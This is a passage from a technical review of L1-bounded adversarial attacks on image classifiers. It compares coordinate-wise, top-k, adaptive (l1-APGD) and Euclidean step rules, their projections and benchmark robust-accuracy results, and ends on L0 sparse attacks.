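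| Iteration | Coordinate chosen | Perturbation after projection | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |
| 2 | Second | (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | Third | (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| 4 | Fourth | (0, −0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.0 |

The fourth step makes the result worse. It raises the total change to 1.4, and the projection removes the excess by taking 0.1 from every coordinate, including the first, where the change was most valuable. Steps of 0.1 avoid this overshoot and reach a gain of 1.55, but they need ten gradients.

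Removing blocked coordinates doesn't help with those that are almost blocked. A pixel value of 254/255 still has room to brighten, so the attack may choose it and use a whole gradient computation to change it by only 1/255. Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) discuss the same weakness in general optimisation in *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent*, where a step that a bound cuts short is called a "bad" step. If bounds are the only constraints, at most half of the steps are bad, because a coordinate that has just hit its bound has room to move back the next time the method chooses it. That guarantee no longer holds when the coordinates must also add up to a fixed total. An L1 attack is in a similar position once it has used its whole budget, since it can then change one coordinate further only by changing others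 less.

### When changing one coordinate at a time is efficient

Outside adversarial attacks, changing one coordinate at a time is an established method called coordinate descent. Its greedy version, which always picks the largest gradient entry, is the Gauss–Southwell rule. According to *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016), the rule goes back to Gauss, and Southwell popularised it for solving linear systems.

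Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, treat the rule as steepest descent in the L1 norm and compare it with choosing coordinates at random. They assume a strongly convex function of n coordinates, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Let K be the fastest rate at which any gradient entry changes as its own coordinate moves. Let μ be the smallest curvature when distance is measured in L2, and μ₁ the corresponding constant for L1. Each step then multiplies the remaining error by at most

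random choice (on average): 1 − μ/(nK)

greedy choice: 1 − μ₁/K

Since μ₁ lies between μ/n and μ, the greedy guarantee is never worse and can be up to n times better. Its advantage is largest when one gradient entry changes much more slowly than the others and disappears when all entries change at the same rate.

The greedy rule therefore makes good use of its steps, but each step must also take little computation. Nutini and colleagues say that coordinate descent can beat ordinary gradient descent when n coordinate updates take about as much computation as one full gradient step. This condition holds when each coordinate interacts with only a few others, as in a grid where every point has at most four neighbours. After changing a coordinate, the method updates a handful of gradient entries and uses a sorted data structure to find the new largest one.

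An attack on an image classifier can't reduce computation this way. A change to one pixel spreads through the later layers of the network, so the attacker normally has to run the whole network forwards and backwards to get the next gradient. Each run computes all 3,072 entries of the gradient, but the plain attack uses only one. Making 3,072 updates therefore takes 3,072 full gradient computations, instead of the equivalent of about one.

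The greedy rule is most wasteful on a function with equal curvature in every coordinate and no interactions between coordinates. One full gradient step of the right length reaches the minimum of such a function, while the greedy rule fixes one coordinate per gradient and may need 3,072 steps, one for each coordinate. A network's loss is not convex and the attack is constrained, so these results are only a rough guide to how an attack behaves.

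### Plain and denser steps compared

Tramèr and Boneh compared the plain step with SLIDE, which changes many coordinates per step. They attacked two undefended networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, for up to 1,000 steps and plotted the cross-entropy loss. With a suitable number of coordinates per step, SLIDE raised the loss far faster than the plain attack and did much better than an attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method.

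The result matters most for adversarial training, where an attack has to run on every training image. Tramèr and Boneh used 20 L1 iterations per image on CIFAR-10, after finding that ten were too few. Their L1 radius was about 7.84, and moving one coordinate to its limit per iteration would take about 16 iterations just to reach that radius.

This is good evidence that the plain step is slow, but it doesn't show how much the step would overstate robust accuracy. The networks had no defence, and in another of Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, SLIDE with restarts reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.2%. Much of the later rise in loss may therefore come from images that the network already misclassified. They also don't report whether the plain attack in this comparison skipped blocked coordinates, so the loop may explain part of its poor result.

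At very small radii, however, a step that changes one coordinate can work better than one that changes many. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with L1 radii of at most 64/255, about 0.25. At the largest radius, one step that changed a single coordinate by the full radius lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 92.88%. One step of their L1 PGD, which changed about 2,937 coordinates on average, lowered it only to 94.26%.

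The reversal makes sense because most coordinates have room for a change of 0.25, so the box rarely limits the step and the single-coordinate step is best under the linear approximation. Spreading 0.25 over 2,937 coordinates changes each by less than 0.0001 on average. The experiment provides little evidence about moderately dense steps such as SLIDE's, and its radii are far below the usual 12. However, it suggests that the plain step fails mainly when the budget is much larger than the room for change in one coordinate.

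### The best linear step over the ball and the box

The L1 step is sparse because the usual derivation ignores the valid box. Croce and Hein add the box to the linear problem. For a step v from the clean image, the attacker solves

maximise g·v over v, subject to ‖v‖₁ ≤ ε and x + v ∈ [0,1]^d

Moving a coordinate against its gradient entry would lower the gain and use up budget, so the best step never does it. The attacker can therefore write v_i = sign(g_i) m_i, where m_i is the size of the change. Let b_i again be the room of coordinate i, now measured in the direction of its gradient entry. The problem becomes

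maximise Σ |g_i| m_i, subject to Σ m_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ m_i ≤ b_i

Each unit of budget used on coordinate i increases the objective by |g_i|, and coordinate i can take at most b_i units. The solution is to fill the coordinates in decreasing order of |g_i| until the budget runs out, which may leave the last one only partly filled.

No other allocation can do better. Suppose coordinate i still has room, and coordinate j has a nonzero change but a gradient entry that is smaller in absolute value. Moving a small amount t of the budget from j to i leaves the total unchanged and raises the gain by t(|g_i| − |g_j|). The attacker can repeat this until the coordinates with the largest entries are full.

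In the four-coordinate example, the rooms are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The gradient entries are already in decreasing order of size, so the attacker fills the first three coordinates, which uses 0.9 of the budget, and gives the remaining 0.1 to the fourth. The step is (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1), with a gain of

0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.55

The clipped single-coordinate step gains 0.4. The new step achieves with one gradient what the plain attack achieved with ten, even when the plain attack excluded blocked coordinates and used a well-chosen step size.

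Croce and Hein's formal statement of this result sorts the gradient entries in the wrong order, but their proof uses the correct one. Code that followed the statement would fill the fourth coordinate first and return (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8), which gains only 0.6.

Two years earlier, Kang, Sun and colleagues had used the same idea in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), solving this linear problem inside a Frank–Wolfe attack on ImageNet classifiers. The pseudocode in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) likewise adds up the moves of the coordinates with the largest gradient entries and finds how many fit within the radius. Ramesh and colleagues later found a similar pattern for coordinates that have bounds and must add up to a fixed total. Their steepest L1 step can change more than two coordinates, but it moves the extra ones all the way to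 their bounds.

### How many coordinates the best step changes

The number of changed coordinates depends on how much room each pixel has to move. Croce and Hein calculate the average number for an image whose pixel values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. Then x_i and 1 − x_i have the same distribution, so every room b_i is also uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the sign of the gradient entry. The sorting order depends only on the gradient and doesn't affect this distribution. The number of changed coordinates is therefore the number of independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 needed for their sum to reach ε.

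The count exceeds m exactly when the first m rooms add up to less than ε. Adding these probabilities over all m gives the average:

E[k] = Σ P(b_1 + … + b_m < ε), for m from 0 to d − 1

The sum of uniform random numbers follows the Irwin–Hall distribution, which gives each probability. At ε = 12, the average number of coordinates is about 24.7.

A shorter calculation shows where this number comes from. Each room is 0.5 on average, so filling k of them uses k/2 on average. The total usually overshoots the budget a little. The room that crosses the limit tends to be a large one, about 2/3 on average, and about half of it lies beyond the limit. The average total is thus close to ε + 1/3, which gives

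E[k] ≈ 2(ε + 1/3) = 2ε + 2/3

The estimate depends less than it might seem on pixel values being independent and uniform, which they aren't in real photographs. If a gradient entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, a coordinate of any brightness has an average room of (x_i + (1 − x_i))/2 = 0.5. The count can still differ from image to image. A budget of 12 fills exactly 24 coordinates if every pixel is mid-grey, but only 12 if every pixel is black or white, because each coordinate then has a room of either 1 or 0.

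### What the result justifies

Croce and Hein use the calculation to justify the denser steps in SLIDE and in the attack of Maini and colleagues. It shows that a large L1 step should change more than one coordinate, but how many depends on the length of the step. For a step as long as the radius, the average is 24.7, close to the 31 coordinates that SLIDE changes per step. But SLIDE's steps are only about a quarter of that length, and for a step of 3 from the clean image, the same formula gives fewer than seven coordinates.

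The gap is much wider for l1-APGD, whose first steps change a fifth of all coordinates, about 614 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein argue that changing only about 2ε coordinates at a time would make progress too slow for the usual number of iterations. That may well be right, but it is a claim about speed over many iterations, so the evidence for changing hundreds of coordinates has to come from experiments, not from the formula for the best linear step.

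The formula also applies to a step from the clean image, where the whole budget is still available. Later in the attack, the best step may have to undo earlier changes. Suppose the perturbation in the example has reached (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1), and the gradient there is (4, −2, 0.2, 1). The gradient is now smaller in the third coordinate than in the fourth. The best perturbation for this gradient is (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.6), so the attacker should move 0.5 of the budget from the third coordinate to the fourth. This raises g·δ, the linear gain measured from the clean image, from 1.2 to 1.6.

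PGD doesn't make this exchange. If it adds 0.5 to the fourth coordinate and then projects, soft thresholding shrinks the other changes too, giving about (0, −0.17, 0.37, 0.47), and the linear gain falls to 0.87. A Frank–Wolfe attack such as that of Kang and colleagues avoids the problem by using the solution of the linear problem as a target for the whole perturbation and moving part of the way towards it. The formula gives a valid target at every iteration, but it gives the best step to add to the current perturbation only at the start.

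## Step rules for L1 attacks

The practical L1 versions of PGD use a top-k step. The attacker picks the k coordinates whose gradient entries are largest in absolute value and moves each by α/k in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, so the step has L1 length α. With k = 1 this is the plain L1 step, and with k = 3,072 it is the sign step of the L-infinity attack, scaled down to L1 length α.

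The linear gain of a top-k step is α times the average of the k largest absolute gradient entries, so it never rises as k grows. For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and α = 1, the gain is 4 with one coordinate, 3 with two, 2.33 with three and 1.88 with all four. Among steps of L1 length α that move each coordinate by at most α/k, none gains more than the top-k step. The filling argument for the valid box proves this, with every room set to α/k. Choosing k therefore limits how far any single coordinate can move. The attacker gives up some linear gain for a step that fits into the room that pixels have and changes many coordinates per gradient.

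A Frank–Wolfe attack needs no such cap because its linear problem includes the valid box. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that it performed worse than their top-k attack because its step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number. Such steps suit convex functions, but on a network's loss they give too much weight to the first few iterations, and the attack can end up near a poor local maximum. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which uses Frank–Wolfe for its L1 attack, reports only minor changes when its attacks ran for 50 steps instead of 200. This is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's explanation, but an attack that found a good maximum early would give the same result.

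### SLIDE: a fixed number of coordinates

Tramèr and Boneh named their attack SLIDE, for sparse L1 descent. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient at x + δ.
2. Ignore the saturated coordinates, meaning those already at 0 or 1 whose gradient entry points out of the valid range.
3. Keep the entries at or above a chosen percentile of the absolute values. The 99th percentile keeps 1% of them, about 31 coordinates on CIFAR-10.
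4. Move each of these coordinates by α/k in the direction of its sign.
5. Project onto the L1 ball and clip to the valid box.

The original step length was 2 at a radius of about 7.84. Croce and Hein scaled it to 3.06 for a radius of 12. Each step then moves each of the 31 coordinates by about 0.1, and the attack can use its whole budget in four steps.

Tramèr and Boneh tested SLIDE's strength by comparing it with the slower elastic-net attack, EAD, which penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. SLIDE ran for 100 steps with 20 restarts. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the robust accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most 1.8 percentage points, and neither attack was consistently stronger.

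Ignoring saturated coordinates prevents the endless loop of the plain step. But once the budget is full, the projection shrinks every changed coordinate by the same amount, including the saturated ones that the step left alone. These drop below their limits, and SLIDE may have to use part of the next step to push them back.

### A random number of coordinates

Maini and colleagues draw k, the number of coordinates to change, at random between 5 and 20 at every step. On CIFAR-10 their step length is 1 and the radius is 12, so each chosen coordinate moves by 0.05 to 0.2, and the attack needs at least 12 steps to reach the radius from zero. They run 50 iterations in training and 100 in testing. By default the attack runs twice, once from a zero perturbation and once from a random one. Like SLIDE, it chooses only coordinates that can still move.

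For a step of length 1 from the clean image, the best linear step over the ball and the box would change fewer than three coordinates on average. Maini and colleagues also spread their steps over more coordinates than is optimal under the linear approximation. They chose k at random because they observed less gradient masking in the networks they trained this way. Tramèr and Boneh had also randomised k in training, drawing a share between 0.5% and 20% of the coordinates for each attack.

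These reasons concern training, but varying k may also help in testing, because a step in a few coordinates can sometimes move a perturbation that a step in many coordinates leaves unchanged.

### How the projection can cancel a step

In an example with three coordinates, a radius of 1 and no valid box, the perturbation is δ = (0, 0, 1) and the gradient is g = (1, 0.1, 0.9). The linear gain g·δ is 0.9. Moving budget from the third coordinate to the first would raise the gain, since the first coordinate's gradient is 1 and the third's is 0.9.

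A top-k step of length 0.6 with k = 3 adds 0.2 to every coordinate and gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.2). The total is now 1.6, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate to bring it back to 1, which gives (0, 0, 1) again. If the gradient stays the same, the attack will repeat this forever.

A step of the same length in the first coordinate alone gives (0.6, 0, 1). The projection subtracts 0.3 from both nonzero coordinates and leaves (0.3, 0, 0.7). The linear gain rises by 0.03 to 0.3 + 0.63 = 0.93. With k = 2, the step adds 0.3 to the first and third coordinates, and the projection cancels the step, as it did with k = 3.

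In any number of dimensions, the projection undoes the step when the perturbation already has L1 norm ε, the k chosen coordinates include all of its nonzero coordinates, and the gradient has the same sign as the perturbation at each of these. The step increases the magnitude of every chosen coordinate by α/k. Subtracting α/k from each magnitude restores the old perturbation, whose norm is exactly ε, so this subtraction is the projection.

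If at least one changed coordinate is not among the k, the projection subtracts less than α/k, and the new coordinates keep the difference. Suppose the perturbation changes 40 coordinates by 0.3 each, which uses the full radius of 12. SLIDE adds 0.099 to 31 coordinates, of which 21 are among the 40 and ten are new. The projection then removes the excess of 3.06 equally from all 50 coordinates, or 0.061 from each. The 31 chosen coordinates end up 0.037 higher and the other 19 end up 0.061 lower, so a step of length 3.06 shifts only about 1.16 of the budget.

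A large k also limits how concentrated the perturbation can become. If the gradient stays constant and nothing saturates, the attack selects the same k coordinates at every step and ends up changing each by ε/k. With ε = 12, this change is 0.39 for k = 31 but only 0.039 for k = 307. The best linear perturbation at this radius moves about 25 coordinates to their limits, so k = 31 comes much closer to it than k = 307.

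A very small k causes the opposite problem. With k = 3, a step of length 3.06 would move each coordinate by 1.02, more than any pixel can move, so the box cuts off much of the step. The best k should therefore lie in between and fall as the perturbation becomes more concentrated.

### l1-APGD: adjusting k and the step size

Croce and Hein built this adjustment into l1-APGD. The attack starts with k at 20% of the coordinates, 614 on CIFAR-10, and a step length equal to the radius. It keeps the perturbation with the highest loss so far. After every 4% of the iterations, rounded up, it reaches a checkpoint and does the following:

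1. Count the coordinates that the best perturbation changes, and set k to this number divided by 1.5.
2. If the new k is at least 95% of the previous one, divide the step length by 1.5, but never let it fall below a tenth of the radius.
3. If k has fallen by more than 5%, restore the step length to the full radius and continue from the best perturbation.

In an attack with 100 iterations and a radius of 12, checkpoints come every four iterations. If the best perturbation changes 300 coordinates at the first checkpoint, k drops from 614 to 200 and the step length stays at 12. If it changes 150 at the second, k drops to 100 and the step length again stays at 12. If the count then stays at 150, the step length falls to 8, then to 5.3, and reaches its minimum of 1.2 after six cuts, or 24 iterations. The attack uses long steps when the count falls because sparser steps may reach new parts of the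 feasible set. It shortens them when the count is steady, which suggests that they have become too long to make progress.

Dividing by 1.5 makes k smaller than the number of coordinates that the best perturbation changes, so a step from that perturbation can't cover all of them, and the projection can't cancel it completely. Croce and Hein instead justify the divisor as a way to refine the early perturbations, which change many more coordinates than the roughly 2ε that the linear analysis suggests. Towards the end of the attack, the average k is around 2ε, although the rule doesn't enforce this.

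Although large values of k are a problem, the attack can start with 614 coordinates because the projection removes most of them within a few iterations. The first step moves 614 coordinates by 0.0195 each, about five of the 255 brightness levels, and uses the whole budget of 12. If the second step chooses half of the same coordinates and 307 new ones, the projection, ignoring the box constraint, subtracts 0.013 from each. This leaves 0.026 in the coordinates chosen twice and 0.0065 in those chosen once. At the third step the projection has to remove another 12 from at most 1,535 coordinates, so it subtracts at least 0.0078 from each that has that much and sets the rest to zero. These include any coordinate chosen in only one of the first two steps and not in the third. The attack thus tries many coordinates in its long early steps and keeps changes only in those whose gradient entries stay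 large.

Unlike SLIDE, l1-APGD does not exclude saturated coordinates. The exact projection keeps them at their limits if they overshoot by at least the threshold, so the part of the step in these coordinates is not wasted.

The stronger version of the attack searches three balls in turn, spending 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, 30% at 2ε and 40% at ε. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its result onto the smaller feasible set and restarts l1-APGD from there. Croce and Hein reason that the images with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the feasible set, such as its edges, which take many iterations to find. In a larger ball, the same images lie in the interior, where the attack can approach them from any direction.

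The first 60 iterations produce images outside the allowed radius, so only the last 40 can produce valid adversarial examples. On the two networks where Croce and Hein compared the versions, this one still reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than the version that runs all 100 iterations at radius ε. The fixed-radius version needed only 25 iterations to outperform 100 iterations of SLIDE and of the attack by Maini and colleagues.

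### SLIDE with five values of k

Croce and Hein's main comparison covers 12 CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 test images each and a radius of 12. In one experiment they ran SLIDE for 100 iterations with five values of k. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the networks and the average over all 12. "All three norms" is a network that Maini and colleagues trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, and "masked" is a network with uninformative gradients.

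| Network trained on | k = 3 (0.1%) | k = 9 (0.3%) | k = 31 (1%) | k = 92 (3%) | k = 307 (10%) | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| All three norms | 63.6% | 58.5% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 62.2% | 49.7% |
| L2 | 47.0% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| L-infinity | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| Masked | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
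| Average of all 12 | 50.5% | 43.4% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 33.6% |

The default of 31 coordinates worked best on eight networks. On the L-infinity network, using 307 coordinates would have raised the reported robust accuracy from 14.2% to 59.4%. This is a large error from a setting that papers may not mention, and it is in the direction expected from the cancellation argument.

Ninety-two coordinates worked best on three networks, all of whose training included L1 attacks. Training on concentrated changes may have made these networks relatively more vulnerable to spread-out changes. On the fourth network whose training included L1 attacks, 31 coordinates worked best, but only by 0.9 points.

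Even with the best of the five values of k for each network, SLIDE trailed l1-APGD on 11 of the 12 networks by 1.4 to 11.7 points, so tuning k doesn't close the gap. The remaining difference can't all come from adapting k during the attack, because l1-APGD also adapts its step length, searches larger balls and uses the exact projection.

A fixed percentage also doesn't carry over to other image sizes. For ImageNet, with a radius of 60, Croce and Hein had to retune SLIDE to 0.1% of the coordinates, or about 151 of the 150,528 in the usual 224 × 224 image. On both datasets, the chosen k is about two and a half times the radius, slightly above the 2ε + 2/3 coordinates that the best linear step fills on average. Two datasets and a coarse set of values are thin evidence, but scaling k with the radius is a more sensible starting point than keeping the percentage fixed.

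### Six attacks on the same networks

Croce and Hein also compared SLIDE and l1-APGD with four attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of the highest loss within a radius. Such an attack counts as successful on an image if the perturbation it finds has an L1 norm of at most 12.

- EAD takes ordinary gradient steps followed by soft thresholding, and searches for the best balance between misclassification and small L1 and L2 norms.
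- ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, minimises the norm while it adjusts a penalty for images that the network still classifies correctly.
- B&B, the Brendel and Bethge attack, starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes towards the clean one.
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, repeatedly approximates that boundary by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it.

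Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran 100 for each of nine penalty weights. The table gives robust accuracy for the same five networks, the average over the 11 networks other than the masked one, and the time to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18.

| Network trained on | SLIDE | l1-APGD | EAD | ALMA | B&B | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 66.6% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
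| All three norms | 53.2% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| L2 | 32.3% | 27.1% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| L-infinity | 14.2% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 20.9% |
| Masked | 33.3% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| Average without masked | 38.5% | 32.9% | 39.7% | 42.6% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| Time | 25 s | 27 s | 105 s | 25 s | 149 s | 32 s |

l1-APGD was the strongest attack on every network except the masked one. On six networks it beat the second-best attack by more than four points. On the four networks with L1 attacks in their training, its lead was only 0.5 to 1.4 points, with B&B or EAD close behind (or SLIDE, with a better k). Croce and Hein found the same winner on two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet networks.

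Part of l1-APGD's lead comes from the small number of iterations. In a second round, the attacks had about ten times the budget, and l1-APGD combined ten runs with two different losses. Averaged over the same 11 networks, robust accuracy fell to 29.5% under l1-APGD, 30.3% under B&B and 34.7% under SLIDE. B&B almost caught up, and it was slightly stronger on the network trained on L1 attacks, where robust accuracy was 59.9% under B&B and 60.3% under l1-APGD. ALMA also improved a lot, lowering average robust accuracy to 35.1% from 42.6% in the first round. SLIDE stayed about five points behind l1-APGD, so restarts did not make up for its fixed settings.

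l1-APGD is still faster than B&B. On ImageNet, 100 iterations for 1,000 images took 254 seconds with l1-APGD and 3,612 seconds with B&B, about 14 times as long, although both attacks run the network about equally often.

The masked network uses the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. The network classified 79.4% of clean images correctly, and B&B, ALMA and FAB hardly lowered this. SLIDE lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 41.4% for l1-APGD, and to 28.2% when it changed only three coordinates per step. Changing a few pixels by a large amount may depend less on accurate gradients than changing many pixels slightly.

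The gradient-free Square Attack lowered the accuracy to 20.2%, so both gradient attacks had missed many adversarial images. That SLIDE did better than the other gradient attack here therefore doesn't show that it works well on such networks.

### Whether the 2021 ranking still holds

l1-APGD's designers ran these tests, so an independent comparison is valuable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested L1 attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks. Its score, taken from the earlier benchmark AttackBench, measures how close an attack comes to the best result of a whole pool of attacks.

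For each image, the researchers take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds a given radius is the pool's robust accuracy at that radius, and plotting it against the radius gives a curve called the frontier. A single attack has its own curve, which lies on or above the frontier. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, F the area under the frontier, and R the clean accuracy multiplied by the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. The score is then

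(R − A) / (R − F)

The score equals 1 if the attack matches the pool at every radius. It measures the attack's strength across all radii, whereas robust accuracy at a radius of 12 measures it only at that radius.

The L1 pool contained ALMA and three attacks that were not in the 2021 tests. PDPGD is a primal-dual method that adjusts the perturbation and a penalty weight together. FMN shrinks its radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure. The third is a new version of l1-APGD, which keeps the top-k step, the checkpoint rule for k and the exact projection but adjusts its radius as FMN does. Scionis and colleagues then built combinations of attacks by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack raised the average score most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so an iteration usually takes two.

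Of 4,000 queries per image, the new version of l1-APGD received 2,900, PDPGD 800 and FMN 300. Of 12,000 queries, they received 9,000, 2,700 and 300, respectively. ALMA received none in either case. This agrees with the 2021 tests, where l1-APGD was far ahead of ALMA. Scionis and colleagues call APGD one of the best attacks for L1.

The shares do not quite rank the attacks, however, because an attack that succeeds on the same images as one already chosen adds nothing to the combination, even if it is strong on its own. The pool also left out SLIDE, EAD and B&B. The comparison therefore supports ranking l1-APGD's step rule first, but it does not show whether B&B is still second.

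It also shows that the 2021 attack remains competitive as part of AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. AutoAttack's L1 version combines the original l1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack. On 13 networks not used to build the combinations, AutoAttack scored between 96.3% and 99.2%. The new combination with 12,000 queries scored between 98.3% and 99.2%, and did at least as well on every network. The largest difference was 2.1 points. Some of that may come from the method, since AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and its curve was approximated by straight lines between ten tested radii. Where the true curve lies below those lines, AutoAttack's score is too low.

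### The case for Euclidean steps

All the top-k rules assume that an L1 attack should move a limited number of coordinates by equal amounts. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this assumption causes problems in adversarial training, because coordinate steps strongly favour sparse perturbations. A network trained on these can learn to resist only sparse perturbations, which leaves it vulnerable to denser ones within the same L1 limit.

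They replace the top-k step with the normalised gradient of the L2 attack, and still project onto an L1 ball:

u = δ + α g / ‖g‖₂

The step length α is √ε, or about 3.46 for a radius ε of 12. During training, the attack projects onto a ball of twice the usual radius.

In theory this step has an advantage because it matches the Euclidean projection, so the attack can stop only where no small allowed move raises the linear approximation. In the earlier three-coordinate example, with δ = (0, 0, 1) and g = (1, 0.1, 0.9), a step along the gradient with L1 length 0.6 gives (0.3, 0.03, 1.27), which the projection maps to (0.015, 0, 0.985). This moves the perturbation in the right direction, whereas the top-k step with two or three coordinates did not move it at all.

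However, this move raises the linear gain by only 0.0015, one-twentieth as much as the single-coordinate step did. The projection subtracts the same amount from both coordinates, so each moves by only half the difference between their steps of 0.3 and 0.27. A Euclidean step therefore shifts budget slowly between coordinates whose gradient entries are nearly equal.

Euclidean steps also don't produce fully dense perturbations, because the projection sets small changes to zero. Suppose the 3,072 gradient entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero. One step of length 3.46 from the clean image, projected onto a ball of radius 12, changes about 430 coordinates. With the doubled radius of 24, it changes about 770. The first step of l1-APGD changes 614 coordinates, which is between these values. In the first iteration, the two rules therefore differ more in how they divide the budget among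 coordinates than in how many coordinates they change. The Euclidean rule gives more to coordinates with larger gradient entries.

Jiang and colleagues tested their Euclidean step rule in training with a single attack step per image. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12, the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 50.3% under AutoAttack after 0.67 hours of training. Six other fast methods gave between 31.8% and 48.4%. Training with APGD, which uses coordinate steps, gave 55.8% but took 2.58 hours.

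The doubled radius explains much of the improvement over other fast methods. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the ordinary radius of 12, the Euclidean step gave 38.2%, less than two points above the 36.3% of a standard single-step method with a random start. Raising the training radius to 18 gave 48.9%, and 24 gave 50.3%. Isolating the effect of the step would require giving coordinate steps the same larger radius.

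Croce and Hein's training results are also evidence against blaming coordinate steps themselves. Training with SLIDE at a fixed k of 1% failed, while training with l1-APGD, which also moves coordinates by equal amounts, worked. They suspect the cause is too little variation in how many coordinates the attack changes. This would explain why random and adaptive values of k both help, and is consistent with the observation that a network can overfit to sparse perturbations.

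The evidence for Euclidean steps is even weaker for testing a finished network, because a step that works well for training may not find the most adversarial images. Of the attacks in the 2021 tests, EAD is the closest to a Euclidean L1 attack, since it combines gradient steps with soft thresholding. It used nine times as many iterations as l1-APGD but left a higher average robust accuracy, 39.7% against 32.9%. EAD also minimises a different objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the step. A cleaner test would change only the step in l1-APGD and keep its projection, radii and number of iterations. Until Euclidean steps show an advantage in such a test, l1-APGD is the better default for measuring L1 robustness, and Euclidean steps are mainly an option for fast training.

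## Limits on pixel counts, per-coordinate caps and norms between L1 and L2

An L1 limit favors sparse perturbations but doesn't require them. With a limit of 12, the best perturbation for a fixed gradient changes about 25 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, but changing all 3,072 by about 0.004 is also allowed. Zhong and Liu (2024) argue in *Sparse-PGD* that researchers interested in sparse changes should limit the number of changes directly. They cite tests by Jiang and colleagues in which AutoAttack's L1 version fooled networks with spread-out perturbations that SLIDE had missed. Others keep the L1 limit and cap the change to each coordinate, or replace L1 with a norm between L1 and L2.

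### Limiting the number of changed pixels

The L0 norm ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ. It isn't a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged. For images, researchers usually count pixels instead of coordinates, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changes. A limit of 20 pixels therefore allows up to 60 changed coordinates, and each of those pixels can take any valid colour.

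The set of perturbations that change at most a given number of coordinates is not convex. If the limit is one coordinate, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are both in the set, but their midpoint (0.25, 0.25) is outside it because it changes two coordinates. A point can also have more than one nearest point in the set. For example, (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25) are equally close to (0.25, 0.25), and no point in the set is closer.

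Projecting onto this set is still easy. Without the valid box, it keeps the k largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), derived the version with the box. It first clips each pixel's proposed change u_i to the valid range, which gives z_i, and then computes how much keeping z_i reduces the squared distance to u:

gain_i = ‖u_i‖₂² − ‖u_i − z_i‖₂²

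The projection keeps the k pixels with the largest gains. In the earlier example with three grey pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and u = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The clipped changes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the gains are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.01. With a limit of one pixel, the result is (0, 0.5, 0), even though the proposed change to the first pixel was larger.

### PGD0 and why it stalls

Croce and Hein's attack, PGD0, alternates this projection with a step along the gradient that has L1 length α:

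u = δ + α g / ‖g‖₁

The step changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry, and the projection then keeps the changes to only k pixels. A new pixel can therefore replace one of these k only if it changes enough in a single step, because the projection erases any smaller change before the next step can add to it.

Suppose an image has two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and the attack may change only one. The current perturbation is (0.5, 0) and the gradient is (1, 3), so switching to the second pixel would raise the linear gain from 0.5 to 1.5. A gradient step of L1 length 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.3). Keeping the first pixel reduces the squared distance to this point by 0.35, and keeping the second reduces it by only 0.09, so the projection returns (0.5, 0). If the gradient stays the same, the attack never switches pixels. A step of length 2 gives (1, 1.5), where the reductions are 0.75 and 1.25,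 so the attack switches to the second pixel.

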